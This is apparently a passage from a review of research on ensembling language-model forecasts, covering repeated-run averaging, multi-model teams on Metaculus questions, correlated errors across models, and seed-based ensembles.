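As in other ensembles, averaging M independent runs of the same model divides the forecast's variance by M but does not change the error of the model's mean forecast.

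*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. By the 1/M rule, the average of two runs would score about 0.146 and the average of an unlimited number 0.141. That last score is 93% of the score for one run, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.93 between runs.

Averaging improved consistency much more than accuracy. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, and averaging cut the squared error on this test by 76%. Random variation therefore accounted for most of the inconsistency but only a minority of the forecast error.

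*AIA Forecaster* (2025) also finds that averaging independent runs is critical to its system's accuracy, and that minor variations on the average bring no meaningful improvement. Adding a "supervisor" agent that investigates disagreements between the runs improved the forecasts substantially.

### Choosing five samples from five models

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues asked which forecasts to combine when the budget allows only five per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, all resolved between May and July of that year.

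The researchers used four general-purpose models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that the forecasting company Mantic had trained further on about 10,000 forecasting questions. Each model made three forecasts per question. The researchers had run the research phase beforehand and put the results in fixed prompts, so a model's three forecasts varied only in how it reasoned from the same information.

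The score for each question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right outcome earns 100. According to Mantic, the extra training raised gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the general-purpose models. Forecasting 18.8% every time, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3.

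Aitchison and colleagues scored all 101 ways of dividing five samples among the models, with at most three samples from any one model. They then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it.

| Model | Samples in the best team | Points lost without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | About 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | About 0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | Less than 0.1 |
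| GPT-5 | 1 | Less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made nearly interchangeable forecasts. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from theirs.

In a second test, the researchers mixed three-sample averages in varying proportions. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while shifting weight to the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7. That first mixture also doubled the samples from three to six, so additional sampling probably explains little of the larger gain.

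Neither test compares five samples from one model with five from a mixture. The limit of three samples per model excluded 25 combinations, including every single-model team, so the best team had to be mixed. Aitchison and colleagues measured diversity by how far the predicted probabilities diverged, and did not report error correlations within or between models.

The sample is also small, at 113 questions. If Grok 4 gives an event 80% and the other four samples give it 10%, the team's average is 24%, rather than the 10% it would be without Grok 4. If the event happens, the difference adds 100 × log₂(2.4), or 126 points, on that question and 1.1 points to the average over all questions. One such question could account for most of Grok 4's 1.7 points, unless its unusual forecasts lowered the team's score on other questions. The researchers calculated no confidence intervals, and they chose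 and scored the teams on the same questions. They consider the ranking of the models more reliable than the size of each contribution, but a single question could change the ranking too.

The mixture also provides little evidence about architecture, because the five models differ in training data, size and training method. The fine-tuned model's accuracy, at least, comes from extra training rather than a new design.

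### How strongly different models' errors are correlated

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports how strongly forecast errors were correlated among three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 Metaculus questions. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The models' Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, respectively. These figures and each model's average bias imply that the mean of the three forecasts would score about 0.150, which is 15% better than the models' average score and 7% better than the score of Claude, the best of the three.

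The correlation of 0.77 is well below the 0.93 between runs of GPT-5.1, which suggests that a different model adds more than another run. The comparison is rough because the questions, models and access to search all differed.

The error correlation of 0.77 does not establish Spiro's conclusion that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". Errors are correlated partly because every forecast is compared with the same outcome, as in the example of the weather front. If half the events happen and two models make unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The correlation of 0.77 correctly shows that averaging can reduce the Brier score only a little, but it is partly due to the unpredictability of the events.

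A model's training data may also contain the answer to a question. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks, although leaving them out hardly changed the correlation. In Douven's study, the accuracy gap between large cloud models and small local ones was 35.8% on the main set of questions but only 8.9% on those resolved after every model's training data ended. If only some members of an ensemble were trained on an answer, the members' errors will look more independent than they would on a real forecast.

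Simple averages of different models' forecasts have had mixed results. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and combining them improved on the average member's Brier score by only 0.0047, or about 1%. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean of four models' forecasts scored 0.219, slightly worse than the best single model's 0.217.

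Learned weights have done better. Douven fitted them on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 newer ones, where the combination beat all 15 models. A logistic regression worked about as well as a neural network, so a weighted sum was enough to get most of the benefit. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) paired weaker models. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. Each group offered about 70 pairs on average, so finding one good pair after seeing the results is easier than choosing it in advance. Adding more models did not consistently help.

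Most of these studies lack a same-model control. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), an early experiment, asked 12 models about 31 events three times each, so it combines diversity from repeated samples with diversity from different models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites one comparison in which discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models but not those of groups of copies of one model. The cited study did not measure whether the different models' errors were less alike than the copies' errors.

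### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Much larger datasets exist for exam questions. As with image classifiers, researchers have to correct agreement between models for their accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 349 models on HuggingFace, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% if models picked wrong answers at random. For 71 models on Helm, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed the random rate.

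The researchers then used regression to find which features predict this agreement. The table shows the change in percentage points, with the last row calculated from their coefficients.

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

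On Helm, accuracy was clearly a better predictor than the developer. On HuggingFace, sharing an architecture mattered slightly more than sharing a developer, and both mattered more than one standard deviation of accuracy. But when two models are each two standard deviations more accurate than average, accuracy adds 14.6 points. The architecture figure may overstate the effect of design, because models with the same base architecture often start from the same released weights.

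Models from different developers can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a correction that also takes account of the models' probabilities. Their measure, called CAPA, is

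(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree if they were as accurate as these two. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), or 65.3% in total. If the observed agreement is 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

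Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. A preliminary analysis suggested that alternative architectures such as Mamba, which does not use the transformer's attention mechanism, may not add enough diversity to prevent the trend.

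Capability is the most consistent predictor of shared mistakes, though developer and architecture also matter. This evidence applies only partly to forecasts of world events. Exam questions have known answers, and a few errors in the answer keys would make accurate models appear to share mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the measure Kim, Garg and colleagues used cannot distinguish between them.

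### Retraining language models with new seeds

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) comes closest to comparing random-seed ensembles with ensembles of different models. They measured how well ensembles predict the next token of recent web text. Their "spread" is the Jensen gap, adjusted for ensemble size. The table gives the fitted values for models with one billion weights, in thousandths of a nat (a unit of logarithmic loss) per byte of text.

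| Models | What differs between members | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | Seed | 20.7 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | Seed | 21.6 |
| Delphi | Seed | 24.9 |
| Pythia | Seed | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | Model generation, including data and training | 28.9 |

The mixed pairs had 7–40% more spread than the seed ensembles. The Qwen models come from one developer, so models from different companies might differ more. The Qwen models are also more accurate for their size than the others. Spread falls within each family as models improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy could show a wider gap. The Pythia value is extrapolated from a fit to models with at most 405 million weights.

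A tenfold increase in model size reduced the spread by about 17–37%, depending on the family. The errors that members share fell faster, so averaging removed a growing part of the avoidable loss. The absolute gain was still small, as combining the predictions of three Delphi models with 9.7 billion weights lowered the loss by 2.4%. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

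Kim, Kotha and colleagues varied only the starting weights or only the data order of their 300-million-parameter models, both of which the random seed controls. Either change alone gave most of the gain from ensembling, with data order helping slightly more. Fort and colleagues had found that starting weights helped more in image classifiers.

How long the members train separately matters more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models together up to some point and then continued them separately with the data in different orders. Their fitted formula for the share of the spread lost is

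0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing half of the training loses about 63% of the spread, and sharing 90% loses about 82%.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have retrained one language model with several seeds and compared its forecasts of world events with those of different models. Training a frontier model several times would be extremely expensive, and the public models that have been trained with many seeds are mostly too small to forecast well. It would be cheaper to repeat Mantic's extra training of gpt-oss-120b with new seeds, but all the copies would share the original pretraining. Based on the pattern that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found, they would probably differ much less than models trained separately from the start.
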